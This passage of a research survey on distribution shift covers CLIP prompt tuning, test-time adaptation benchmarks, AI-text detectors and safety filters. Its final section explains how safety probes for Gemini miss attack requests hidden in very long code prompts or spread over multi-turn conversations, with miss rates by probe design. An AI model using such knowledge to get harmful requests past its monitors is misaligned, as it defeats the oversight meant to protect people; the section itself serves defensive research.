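| CoCoOp (prompt depends on the image) | 2022 | 71.0% | 59.9% |
| MaPLe (prompts for both encoders) | 2023 | 70.7% | 60.3% |
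| PromptSRC (stays close to the original CLIP) | 2023 | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| MPCLe | 2026 | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| ProCAP | 2026 | 72.1% | 60.6% |

CoOp gained 4.8 points on ImageNet and 2.1 under shift, and the best average under shift has risen by only 0.2 points since 2023. Even CoOp's gain under shift is uncertain, because in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024), CoOp averaged 57.7% on the same shifted sets, half a point above zero-shot CLIP. It was slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP on sketches and renditions.

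Training on images from several domains may help more. *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains prompts on all but one of a benchmark's domains and tests them on the remaining one. It reports an average gain of 4.8% over zero-shot CLIP.

### Calibration after prompt learning

Learned prompts can also make CLIP's confidence less reliable. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In the 2024 study of miscalibration, CoOp's average ECE on the four shifted sets was 7.18%, compared with 4.79% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-A, CoOp's ECE was 15.34%, compared with 8.34% for zero-shot CLIP. The study's remedy, which limits how far training moves the text vectors of labels outside the task, lowered CoOp's average ECE to 4.89% and raised its accuracy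 under shift by 2 points.

Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models*, tried to improve accuracy and calibration together. Their method, CalShift, adds two penalties to CLIP's loss when training CoOp's prompts:

L = L_CLIP + λ₁ I(θ) + λ₂ CMP

Penalising the Fisher information, I(θ), favours solutions whose probabilities change little when the parameters change slightly. The confidence misalignment penalty (CMP) applies to misclassified images and is meant to discourage confident mistakes. Neither penalty uses target images or a density ratio, so CalShift does not correct for any particular shift.

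The paper defines CMP as the probability of the correct class divided by the total probability of the wrong classes that outrank it. Minimising this ratio would reward more confident mistakes. If the correct class has probability 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6, the ratio is 0.5, but if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to 0.125. The experiments presumably used the inverse ratio or the opposite sign.

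The Fisher penalty raised accuracy on all eight shifted benchmarks that Khan and colleagues tested. The gain was 3.5 points on Office-Home, which contains images of household objects in several styles, and 0.8 to 1.6 points on the four ImageNet variants. Average accuracy on those four rose to 60.4%, about the same as with the 2023 prompt methods.

The confidence penalty improved calibration only slightly on the shifted benchmarks. The largest reduction in ECE that Khan and colleagues report on them is 5.82% in relative terms, from 2.92% to 2.75% on Office-Home. On ImageNet-A, ECE fell from 15.34% to 15.00%, still far above zero-shot CLIP's 8.34%. Khan and colleagues tested the Fisher penalty for accuracy and the confidence penalty for calibration on these benchmarks, so the results do not show whether the two work together. The results on ImageNet itself are also hard to trust, because the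 paper reports an accuracy of 83.7% for CoOp with 16 images per class, about 12 points higher than other papers do.

### Where the comparison stood in 2026

For full fine-tuning, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared a dozen methods on a mid-sized CLIP model. The table shows some of them, with the average over the same four ImageNet variants:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
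|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| LP-FT | 82.1% | 59.4% |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| CaRot | 83.2% | 64.0% |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 65.5% |

LP-FT recovered what plain fine-tuning had lost under shift but did no better than zero-shot CLIP. FLYP keeps CLIP's text encoder as the head and fine-tunes with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. CaRot and TRACER add self-distillation, which penalizes the model for departing from a teacher model. CaRot's teacher is a moving average of the model's recent weights, so it gradually becomes the same as the model and the penalty fades. TRACER's teacher averages the weights from all of training, with the beginning and end counting most, so the original CLIP continues to influence the model.

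TRACER also had the lowest average ECE under shift, 7.3%, compared with 14.7% for LP-FT. Its accuracy advantage depends on the model. On a larger CLIP it beat CaRot by 1.2 points under shift, but FLYP, CaRot and TRACER were within 0.03 points of each other on a CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

Weight interpolation looks weaker in a second comparison, which used a smaller CLIP model. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), WiSE-FT had the highest average accuracy under shift, at 58.1%, compared with 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 56.6% for plain fine-tuning. However, WiSE-FT scored 4.7 points lower on ImageNet than plain fine-tuning. FLYP was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP under shift, so the ranking of methods changes with the model and the training recipe.

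Researchers still combine interpolation with newer methods because it requires no further training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) applies it after fine-tuning CLIP with a penalty on the complexity of the learned function. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) instead restricts changes in the image encoder to directions that correspond to recognisable features.

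### Multimodal language models

The methods that protect CLIP do not automatically help a model that generates text. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small multimodal language model from Google, on about 444,000 questions about images from the dataset VQAv2. They used LoRA throughout and tested the model on nine other question sets:

| Method | VQAv2 | Average of nine other sets |
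|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3% | 62.6% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Weight interpolation | 71.4% | 53.5% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 62.2% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 63.6% |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on every set, so it left no lost robustness to recover. Interpolating the fine-tuned model with a much weaker one lowered accuracy everywhere. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did no harm because it kept the model's structure and pretraining loss, whereas image classifiers often get a new head and a new loss. The low starting accuracy is probably just as important, since a model that answers few shifted questions correctly has little accuracy to lose.

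FTP and SPD limit how far a layer's weights can move from their starting values by scaling any change longer than a distance γ back to length γ. FTP learns a limit for each layer, while SPD restricts only some layers. SPD beat plain fine-tuning by about 1 point on both measures. FTP did worse on VQAv2 but best on the three most distant question sets, averaging 42.0% against 37.8% for plain fine-tuning.

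Covariate shift does not explain all the differences between question sets. People wrote AdVQA's questions to make a model fail, so the selection may have changed p(y|x), as with ImageNet-A. The three most distant sets are separate datasets, whose annotators may have followed different conventions for what counts as a correct answer.

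## Can a classifier adapt while it is in use?

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier during use, without labels or source data. Inputs arrive in a stream, and the classifier must label each one using only what it has received so far. This suits developers who have downloaded a trained model or cannot keep the source data for privacy reasons.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes test-time adaptation from test-time training. In test-time training, the developer adds a second task during source training, such as predicting hidden words, then continues training the model on that task with the unlabelled inputs. Test-time adaptation works on any finished model, but it has to learn from the model's own predictions. Most methods therefore assume that confident predictions are usually right.

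Some methods restore the original model after each input. Others keep their changes, which lets them learn from the whole stream but also lets errors accumulate.

### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021, makes predictions more confident by adjusting a network's normalisation layers. After standardising a feature, such a layer multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent changes only these scales and shifts:

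1. Classify a batch of inputs, for example 64 images.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), and average it over the batch.
3. Take one small gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower the average.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when every label is equally probable. With two labels, it is 0.61 for a 70/30 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 one.

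With two labels, lowering the entropy of a prediction always raises the probability of the label that is already more likely. If a comment filter gives a coded insult a 30% probability of being hateful, that comment's own contribution to the update lowers the probability further. Tent can correct the mistake only because all inputs share the same scales and shifts, so clearer comments in the batch may change them in a way that also raises the insult's probability of being hateful.

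### Prompt tuning and class shifts

TPT (test-time prompt tuning) adapts CLIP to one image at a time:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the image, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. Classify every view and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy.
3. Average the predictions for those views and compute the entropy of the average.
4. Take one gradient step on the vectors that stand for "a photo of a" to lower this entropy.
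5. Classify the image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

TPT averages the predictions for different views before computing entropy, so it favours prompts that give the views the same label. If the classifier gives one view 90% "dog" and another 90% "cat", each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50/50 and has an entropy of 0.69.

TPS uses the same kind of views and filter but keeps the prompt fixed. It adds a trainable shift s_y to each class's text vector t_y. The gradient doesn't have to pass through CLIP's text encoder, which saves a lot of memory.

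### Caches and voting

TDA needs no training. It stores the vectors of a few images for each class, choosing those that CLIP labelled most confidently, and adds a similarity score to CLIP's own score:

score(y) = CLIP's score for y + 2 × Σ exp(−5 (1 − sim(h(x), hᵢ)))

The sum runs over the images hᵢ stored under class y, and sim is the cosine similarity. Suppose CLIP scores a sketch of a dog 20.5 for "cat" and 20.0 for "dog". Three stored dogs, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the sketch, add 3.6 to "dog", and three stored cats, each with a similarity of 0.6, add 0.8 to "cat". The totals are 23.6 for "dog" and 21.3 for "cat", so the label changes to "dog". TDA also stores some images of moderate uncertainty and uses them to lower the scores of classes that CLIP might confuse.

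The stored labels are CLIP's own predictions, so a confident mistake counts as evidence for the wrong class. *Unleashing the Potential of All Test Samples* (2025) adds that keeping only confident images discards those near the boundaries between classes, even though these images could help to locate the boundaries.

Cosine similarity may also be a poor way to compare images. In *Covariance-Aware Scoring*, Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 56% to 65% of the variance in CLIP's 512-dimensional image vectors. Similarity scores can then depend mostly on a direction that does little to separate the classes. Their method shrinks high-variance directions before comparing vectors. This also shrinks some of the differences between classes, so they do not claim that it is guaranteed to help. They report the largest gains where the variance is most concentrated.

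ZERO uses TPT's views without its update. It keeps the most confident views, lets each vote for a label and returns the winner.

### The TTABC benchmark

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues released TTABC, which runs more than 20 of these methods in one codebase on the same version of CLIP (ViT-B/16). The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R. The corruptions are the 15 types in ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The last column of the table averages results on ten other datasets, such as flower species and satellite images. These datasets have their own label sets, so the column doesn't measure covariate shift.

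| Method | What it changes or uses | ImageNet | Natural shifts | Corruptions | New label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 66.7% | 57.2% | 25.5% | 63.8% |
| TPT | Prompt | 68.9% | 59.9% | 25.6% | 65.0% |
| DiffTPT | Prompt, with views from an image generator | 68.2% | 59.1% | 26.1% | 65.1% |
| HisTPT | Prompt, with a memory of past images | 66.6% | 57.1% | 25.4% | 63.9% |
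| C-TPT | Prompt, with class vectors pushed apart | 65.9% | 55.6% | 24.8% | 62.7% |
| A-TPT | Prompt, with a limit on the angles between class vectors | 68.5% | 59.7% | 25.2% | 63.2% |
| R-TPT | Prompt, with a defence against adversarial images | 68.7% | 59.6% | 4.5% | 64.0% |
| RLCF | Prompt, with rewards from a larger CLIP | 67.4% | 58.1% | 25.9% | 64.6% |
| PromptAlign | Prompts for both encoders, with stored ImageNet statistics | 69.7% | 60.9% | 28.8% | 64.7% |
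| TPS | Class vectors | 70.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| DPE | Class vectors for text and images, with a cache | 70.2% | 62.3% | 27.7% | 66.1% |
| BATCLIP | Normalisation layers of both encoders | 66.9% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 64.1% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | – | 57.6% | 26.9% | 64.3% |
| SAR | Normalisation layers, with a filter | – | 57.5% | 31.6% | 63.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with a stricter filter | – | 57.9% | 35.0% | 64.3% |
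| Tent with Panda | Normalisation layers and shuffled copies | – | 57.8% | 31.8% | 64.5% |
| TDA | Cache | 68.4% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 66.5% |
| BoostAdapter | Cache that includes image regions | 68.4% | 58.7% | 28.0% | 66.6% |
| DMN | Short-term and long-term caches | 67.5% | 57.8% | 25.8% | 64.8% |
| ECALP | Graph that links similar images | 70.2% | 60.2% | 29.8% | 68.0% |
| DoTA | Running statistics for each class | 70.7% | 62.5% | 25.8% | 65.9% |
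| OGA | Running statistics for each class | 68.4% | 58.7% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| BCA | Running class statistics and frequencies | 68.1% | 57.6% | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| OnZeta | Running estimate of class frequencies | 71.1% | 59.9% | 29.4% | 69.4% |
| ZERO | Votes over views | 68.9% | 60.9% | 23.0% | 64.1% |
| MTA | Typical vector of the views | 69.0% | 60.8% | 25.4% | 64.9% |
| Panda | Shuffled copies, to remove bias | 65.9% | 57.3% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
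| CALIP | Attention between image parts and class names | 68.4% | 59.5% | 27.1% | 64.9% |

Most gains are small. Only seven of the 27 methods beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 3 points on natural shifts, and even DeYO misclassifies about two in three corrupted images. PromptAlign also falls outside the strict setting, because it starts from prompts trained with labels and uses statistics of the source images.

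TPS has the highest average on natural shifts, 5.8 points above zero-shot CLIP. It also gains 3.6 points on ImageNet, so more than half of the improvement doesn't depend on the shift. Its largest gain is 10.6 points on ImageNet-A, the least clear case of covariate shift among the four, compared with 3 to 5 points on the other three.

### What produces the gains, and at what cost

Huang and colleagues changed parts of TPT and TPS one at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet-A, where zero-shot CLIP reaches 47.9%:

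| Setting | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 64 views, best 10%, one step | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| All 64 views, no filter | 49.1% | 50.8% |
| 20 steps instead of one | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Simple crops and flips as views | 53.8% | 62.0% |
| Learning rate 50 times smaller | 48.1% | 52.0% |

Better views helped TPS more than further training did. Removing the filter lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points, while 19 more steps added only 0.7. TPT gained 4 points from the extra steps but took about 15 times as long to run. With a single step, using more views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. ZERO, which makes no update, does slightly better than TPT on natural shifts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the extra evidence and from a reliable way to judge it. The entropy of CLIP's predictions was a good guide to accuracy on average, with a correlation of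 −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy.

The last row of the table suggests that part of the TPS result doesn't come from adaptation. With a tiny learning rate, TPT scores almost the same as zero-shot CLIP, but TPS still scores 4.1 points higher. TPS starts from class descriptions that include text from GPT-4, whereas zero-shot CLIP uses only "a photo of a" and the class name. Better descriptions probably account for most of the 4.1 points.

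The methods also differ in speed and memory use. DiffTPT takes 21 seconds per image to generate its views, while TPT takes 0.35 seconds and TPS 0.21. Most caching and voting methods take 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. Zero-shot CLIP uses 0.75 GiB of memory, TPS 0.94, TDA 1.34, ZERO 1.78, TPT 3.80 and BATCLIP 8.54. For natural shifts, TPS offers the best accuracy with modest time and memory use.

### Why the best method depends on the shift

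In most natural shifts, the object is still recognisable and the class names are familiar to CLIP, so different crops of a picture give CLIP several chances to recognise the object. That evidence can guide small changes to the class vectors.

Every crop of a noisy image contains the noise. On images with Gaussian noise, ZERO is 3.8% accurate, compared with 13.3% for zero-shot CLIP. This is probably because ZERO's filter keeps the views with the most confident predictions, and on very noisy images those predictions are often wrong.

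Methods that adjust normalisation layers do better on corruptions because noise and blur change a network's internal features. The normalisation layers in the transformer version of CLIP have no stored averages, but their learned scales and shifts still suit clean images.

Tent gained only 1.4 points over zero-shot CLIP, so adjusting the right layers is not enough. DeYO gained 9.5 points by choosing which images to learn from. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy, then cuts each remaining image into patches, shuffles them and classifies the result. If the probability of the predicted label barely falls, the prediction probably didn't depend on the object's shape, so DeYO skips that image too. On natural shifts, DeYO was only 0.7 points better than zero-shot CLIP.

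Adjusting normalisation layers can also reduce accuracy. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, BATCLIP lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 19.9% on natural shifts and from 11.3% to 3.2% on corruptions.

Caches and running statistics work best on the new label sets. Stored examples help a lot with satellite images, whose class names give CLIP little information about how the classes look from above. TDA raised accuracy on these images from 42.0% to 54.1%, which accounts for over 40% of its average gain on the ten datasets.

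Huang and colleagues also tested streams in which images of the same class arrive close together, a form of label shift. Most methods scored close to zero-shot CLIP and got worse as the grouping increased. When all the images of one class arrived before the next class began, MOON, a method designed for such streams, reached 71.0%. Huang and colleagues did not test multimodal language models that generate text, which they list as future work.

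### Collapse during continual updating

TPT normally restores its prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues left out this reset on ImageNet-A, accuracy fell to about 3%. They then repeated the test with views chosen using the true labels, first only views that CLIP classified correctly, and then with some of these replaced by misclassified ones:

| Images | Ordinary TPT | Only correct views | 20% replaced | 50% replaced |
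|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 50.6% | 64.1% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| 501–1,000 | 41.2% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 17.4% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| 2,001–2,500 | 8.8% | 59.8% | 56.4% | 1.2% |
| 7,001–7,500 | 3.3% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 2.6% |

Continual updating therefore works if enough of the evidence is correct. It still worked when a fifth of the correct views were replaced, but not when half were. This is a serious limit, because a classifier that needs adaptation is often wrong. HisTPT, which uses a memory of past images, didn't collapse without resets, but its 47.8% accuracy on ImageNet-A was no better than zero-shot CLIP's.

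The collapse follows from Tent's objective. A model that gives every image the same label with complete certainty has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, and nothing in the objective penalises this solution.

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues described how CLIP's confident errors on corrupted images reinforce themselves during adaptation. Entropy minimisation makes each wrong prediction more certain, and the updated model then favours the same few classes in the next batch. After Tent had adapted CLIP to ImageNet-C, the model's accuracy was 25.2%, its expected calibration error was 40%, and most of its wrong predictions had a confidence above 95%.

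A classifier can be confident in the wrong label even when the right one scored almost as high. CLIP typically multiplies its similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so with two labels, a gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity gives 95% confidence. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, found that for many misclassified images the true class scored only slightly below the top one. Entropy minimisation pushes the true class further down. Their method instead raises all the classes that score close to the top together, relative to the rest. It also updates less strongly towards classes that have already received many updates.

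The method of Kim and colleagues, CDIM, adds DINO v2, an image model trained without text, and leaves its weights fixed. It works in three steps:

1. **Combine the two models.** For each class, average the DINO vectors of the images in the batch, weighted by how similar CLIP finds each image to the class name. Compare each image's DINO vector with these averages, and average the resulting scores with CLIP's.
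2. **Reward variety.** Minimise the average entropy of the more confident images, minus the entropy of the whole batch's average prediction.
3. **Correct the class balance.** Lower the scores of classes that the model has predicted too often.

With the second step, collapse no longer minimizes the loss. If the model labels every image "dog" with certainty, both entropies are zero, and so is the loss. If it labels half the images "dog" and half "cat", each with certainty, the loss is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, which is lower.

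Adding DINO v2 alone cut the calibration error from 40% to 21%, the new objective alone cut it to 10%, and the full method cut it to 5%. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 4.8% over the best competing method on ImageNet-C. DINO v2 isn't a fully independent check on CLIP, because CLIP's similarities determine DINO v2's class vectors.

Rewarding varied predictions also assumes that classes are about equally common, as they are in ImageNet-C. If 0.29% of the posts a moderation filter sees are hateful, an objective that favours equal shares would push the filter to flag far too many harmless posts.

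### Streams of text

Text models collapse too. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, on streams of 7 or 11 tasks, including questions with typing errors and questions in other languages. Without adaptation, it gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. Tent lowered this to 26.8% on average, and to 8.3% for one order of the tasks. All six existing methods they tested did worse than no adaptation.

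The paper's own method, CTTA-T, reached 55.9%. It trains a "student" model to match a "teacher" whose weights slowly follow the student's. It ignores predictions that change too much when it switches off random units, and it regularly resets a random part of the teacher's weights to their original values. Without these resets, it scored 47.6% and did not beat the unadapted model. On a stream of sentiment classification tasks, CTTA-T was 2.5% more accurate than the unadapted model, which beat two of the rival methods. Such small gains are hard to justify when the wrong method or the wrong order of tasks can halve performance.

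### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors have to work on text from new language models and on human writing that changes over time, but recent labelled human text is hard to obtain because any new text may be machine-written. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) adapted detectors using unlabelled texts similar to those the detectors would classify. They call this test-time adaptation, but their main method retrains DistilBERT on both labelled and unlabelled texts, so it is closer to the retraining methods described earlier. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

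The method needs labels for only one class. For new language models, that class is human text:

1. Train a classifier to separate the known human texts from the unlabelled pool, and use it to estimate the share of human texts in the pool.
2. Set aside that share of the pool, choosing the texts that look most human.
3. Treat the rest as machine-written, retrain the classifier and repeat.

This works if human and machine texts are separable, meaning that some classifier in the model class can tell them apart perfectly. Suppose half of the pool is human. A classifier that accepts all human texts must accept at least half of the pool. If it accepts exactly half, it has rejected every machine text, including those from a model with no labelled examples.

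Ren and colleagues tested whether detectors can adapt while in use, on sentences from scientific abstracts and versions rewritten by language models. A detector trained with labels on text from Llama 3.3 recognised 55% of the sentences written by another model, gpt-oss-120b. Adapted detectors came close to, or beat, detectors trained with labels on the model they had to detect. Adaptation also helped when a language model had rewritten machine text to avoid detection. Retraining with labels works as well but takes longer. When GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 34% of the abstracts it wrote. Pangram did much better after an update in May.

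To study changes in human writing, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them up to 2020, before language models were in wide use. For this test, the class with labels was machine text. They also tried a version that added labelled human texts from 2010:

| Detector | Human sentences recognised, 2010 | Human sentences recognised, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on 2010 labels | 85.9% | 73.4% |
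| Adapted, labelled machine text only | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted, also with human labels from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

The detector adapted with only machine labels recognised human writing best in 2020, but it missed more machine text than the detector trained once. A school that wants to avoid false accusations might accept this trade-off, but accuracy on human text alone overstates the benefit of adapting.

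Whether new language models and new human writing habits cause covariate shift depends on whether human and machine text are separable. If every text could come only from a person or only from a machine, its label would be certain. New models and habits would then change which texts arrive but not how to label them, so both would cause covariate shift. But overlap would fail, because some of the new texts could not have occurred in the source distribution.

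The type of shift is less clear for short sentences. If a phrase that only language models used in 2010-style text becomes common among human writers, the probability that a person wrote it rises, so the labelling rule changes. The rule also changes when a new model imitates people more closely. The arrival of a distinctive new model is therefore the better example of covariate shift, while the drift in human writing probably mixes covariate and concept shift. A rise in the share of machine-written text would add label shift, but Ren and colleagues kept the two classes balanced in their tests.

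The experiments also changed only one class at a time. The argument for the method assumes that one class stays the same, so that its labelled examples still represent it in the pool. A developer can generate fresh text from known language models, but not from unknown ones. If human writing changes while unknown models appear, neither class has labelled examples that reliably represent it.

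## What happens to safety filters in deployment?

A safety filter checks whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's answer, breaks a rule, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack. Some filters are text classifiers, which take the text itself as input. They range from fine-tuned encoders such as DeBERTa (86 million parameters) to language models such as Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Others are probes, small classifiers that take as input the protected language model's activations, the vectors it computes internally for each token. The language model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas a second language model of similar size can double the computation per request.

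### Why traffic differs from the training data

OpenAI ran into covariate shift when it built a moderation classifier in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) reports that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. OpenAI's users sent much longer texts, many of them with worked examples for the language model to imitate. The public datasets also defined the categories differently, so part of the drop in performance came from concept shift.

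Harmful texts were also rare. In 10,000 randomly sampled prompts, about four would involve self-harm (0.04%) and two would contain hateful threats (0.017%). Markov and colleagues therefore labelled some prompts chosen at random, some that the current classifier scored as likely violations, and some that it was least sure about. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. Choosing prompts by their score does not change the labelling rule, whereas choosing them by their label would.

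Markov and colleagues also used a form of adversarial alignment. A "critic" scores each representation, and training penalises the gap between its average score on public texts and its average on OpenAI's traffic. This improved results on the traffic, with or without labelled examples from it. Alignment can mix up classes when their proportions differ between the two sources, but the penalty had a weight of only 0.01, which probably limited the damage. They still considered labels from real traffic necessary, and found that once they had enough of these labels, adding public data could make a classifier worse.

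### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Probes can fail much more severely when the inputs get longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. In the long harmful test prompts, the request came before, after or among files of public code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Adding code to a prompt doesn't change whether it requests an attack, so this is close to pure covariate shift.

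The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 10 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. In a 20-token prompt the average is 2, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.9999. The researchers compared several ways of combining the tokens:

- **Attention.** The probe learns which tokens to weight most. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten carry 99.8% of the weight in the short prompt but only 0.4% in the long one.
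- **Maximum of moving averages.** A probe trained on plain averages instead returns the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens.
- **MultiMax.** Each of several scoring units, called heads, returns its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds these up. Ordinary text can't dilute a maximum, but a long prompt has more chances of a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the cutoff, a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance of a false alarm.
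- **Rolling windows.** The probe computes an attention-weighted average over every 10 consecutive tokens and returns the highest. This is the design that Kramár and colleagues selected.
- **Automated search.** AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs. The score took some long prompts into account.

The table gives the error rates, with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as a comparison:

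| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving averages | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
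| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. More long examples would hardly help the averaging probe, because a harmful request barely changes the average activation of a long prompt. After Kramár and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data, 436 long attacks remained, so differences of a point or two between the best designs could be due to chance.

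On public datasets where training and test texts came from the same distribution, the plain attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness. The new designs did not solve every shift either. The rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of the conversations that became harmful over several turns, and the training set had only 41 such conversations. The moving-average probe missed few of these, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

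A probe can also pass its uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This would not have helped the averaging probe if it confidently classified the long attacks as harmless. The study's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

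### Monitoring a filter's scores

Kramár and colleagues knew which shift to test for. To detect unforeseen shifts, Leong applied the KS monitor described earlier to the scores of four filters: DeBERTa, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation, a DeBERTa model with different earlier training. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. The collections included paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), and jailbreak prompts from public databases.

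In 86.8% of 800 tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after 39.7 inputs on average. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, and all 106 failures were false alarms, raised either before the shift began or on the unshifted stream.

The task was also easier than detecting a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the class proportions changed along with the wording. Even a filter that made no mistakes would score the two groups differently and set off the alarm. Some of the collections also had faults. One hid harmful requests in long texts, but the filters received only the first 1,000 characters, which contained nothing harmful in two-thirds of the prompts.

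The delay depended on both the filter and the shift. For paraphrases, it averaged 28 inputs with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. For Singlish, it averaged 32 with DeBERTa and 94 with Llama Guard.

The filter's monitor raised far more false alarms on mixed traffic. Leong set the alarm threshold on harmless prompts from a single dataset, then ran the filter, DeBERTa, on a mixture of those prompts, conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixture. Creative writing caused most of the increase. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test. If they were harmless, the filter's mistakes were a more serious problem than the monitor's false alarms.

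### Weighting after an alarm

When the monitor raised an alarm, Leong tried to restore the coverage of the filters' prediction sets to the 90% target with weighted conformal prediction, which needs a density ratio. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage without weights was 55.5% for Llama Guard and 69.0% for ShieldGemma.

Weighting barely changed the prediction sets or these figures because every weight fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong allowed. This happened because the domain classifier separated the source and target examples perfectly, as it did for every filter except DeBERTa. The classifier had only 300 source and 200 target examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers for Llama Guard, and so few points in so many dimensions are almost always separable.

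The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally means that weighting has reduced precision only slightly, but here it is misleading. Perfect separation by the domain classifier is not evidence of a shift either, because the classifier can overfit. When Leong split harmless prompts at random into two groups, the domain classifier separated Text-Moderation's representations of them with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but was no better than chance on new ones. Testing the domain classifier on held-out examples would reveal the overfitting.

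Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so no weighting of the calibration data could show how the filters score harmful prompts. Weighting can raise the conformal threshold, which puts more labels into each set, and a set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always covers the right answer. Leong did not measure set sizes, so some of the recovered coverage may come from these uninformative sets.

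### When the model changes but the text does not

A probe's inputs can also shift when the developer updates the language model whose activations the probe reads, even if users send the same prompts. The distribution of texts and the rule for labelling them stay the same, but the probe's input is the activation vector, and the same vector may now represent different texts.

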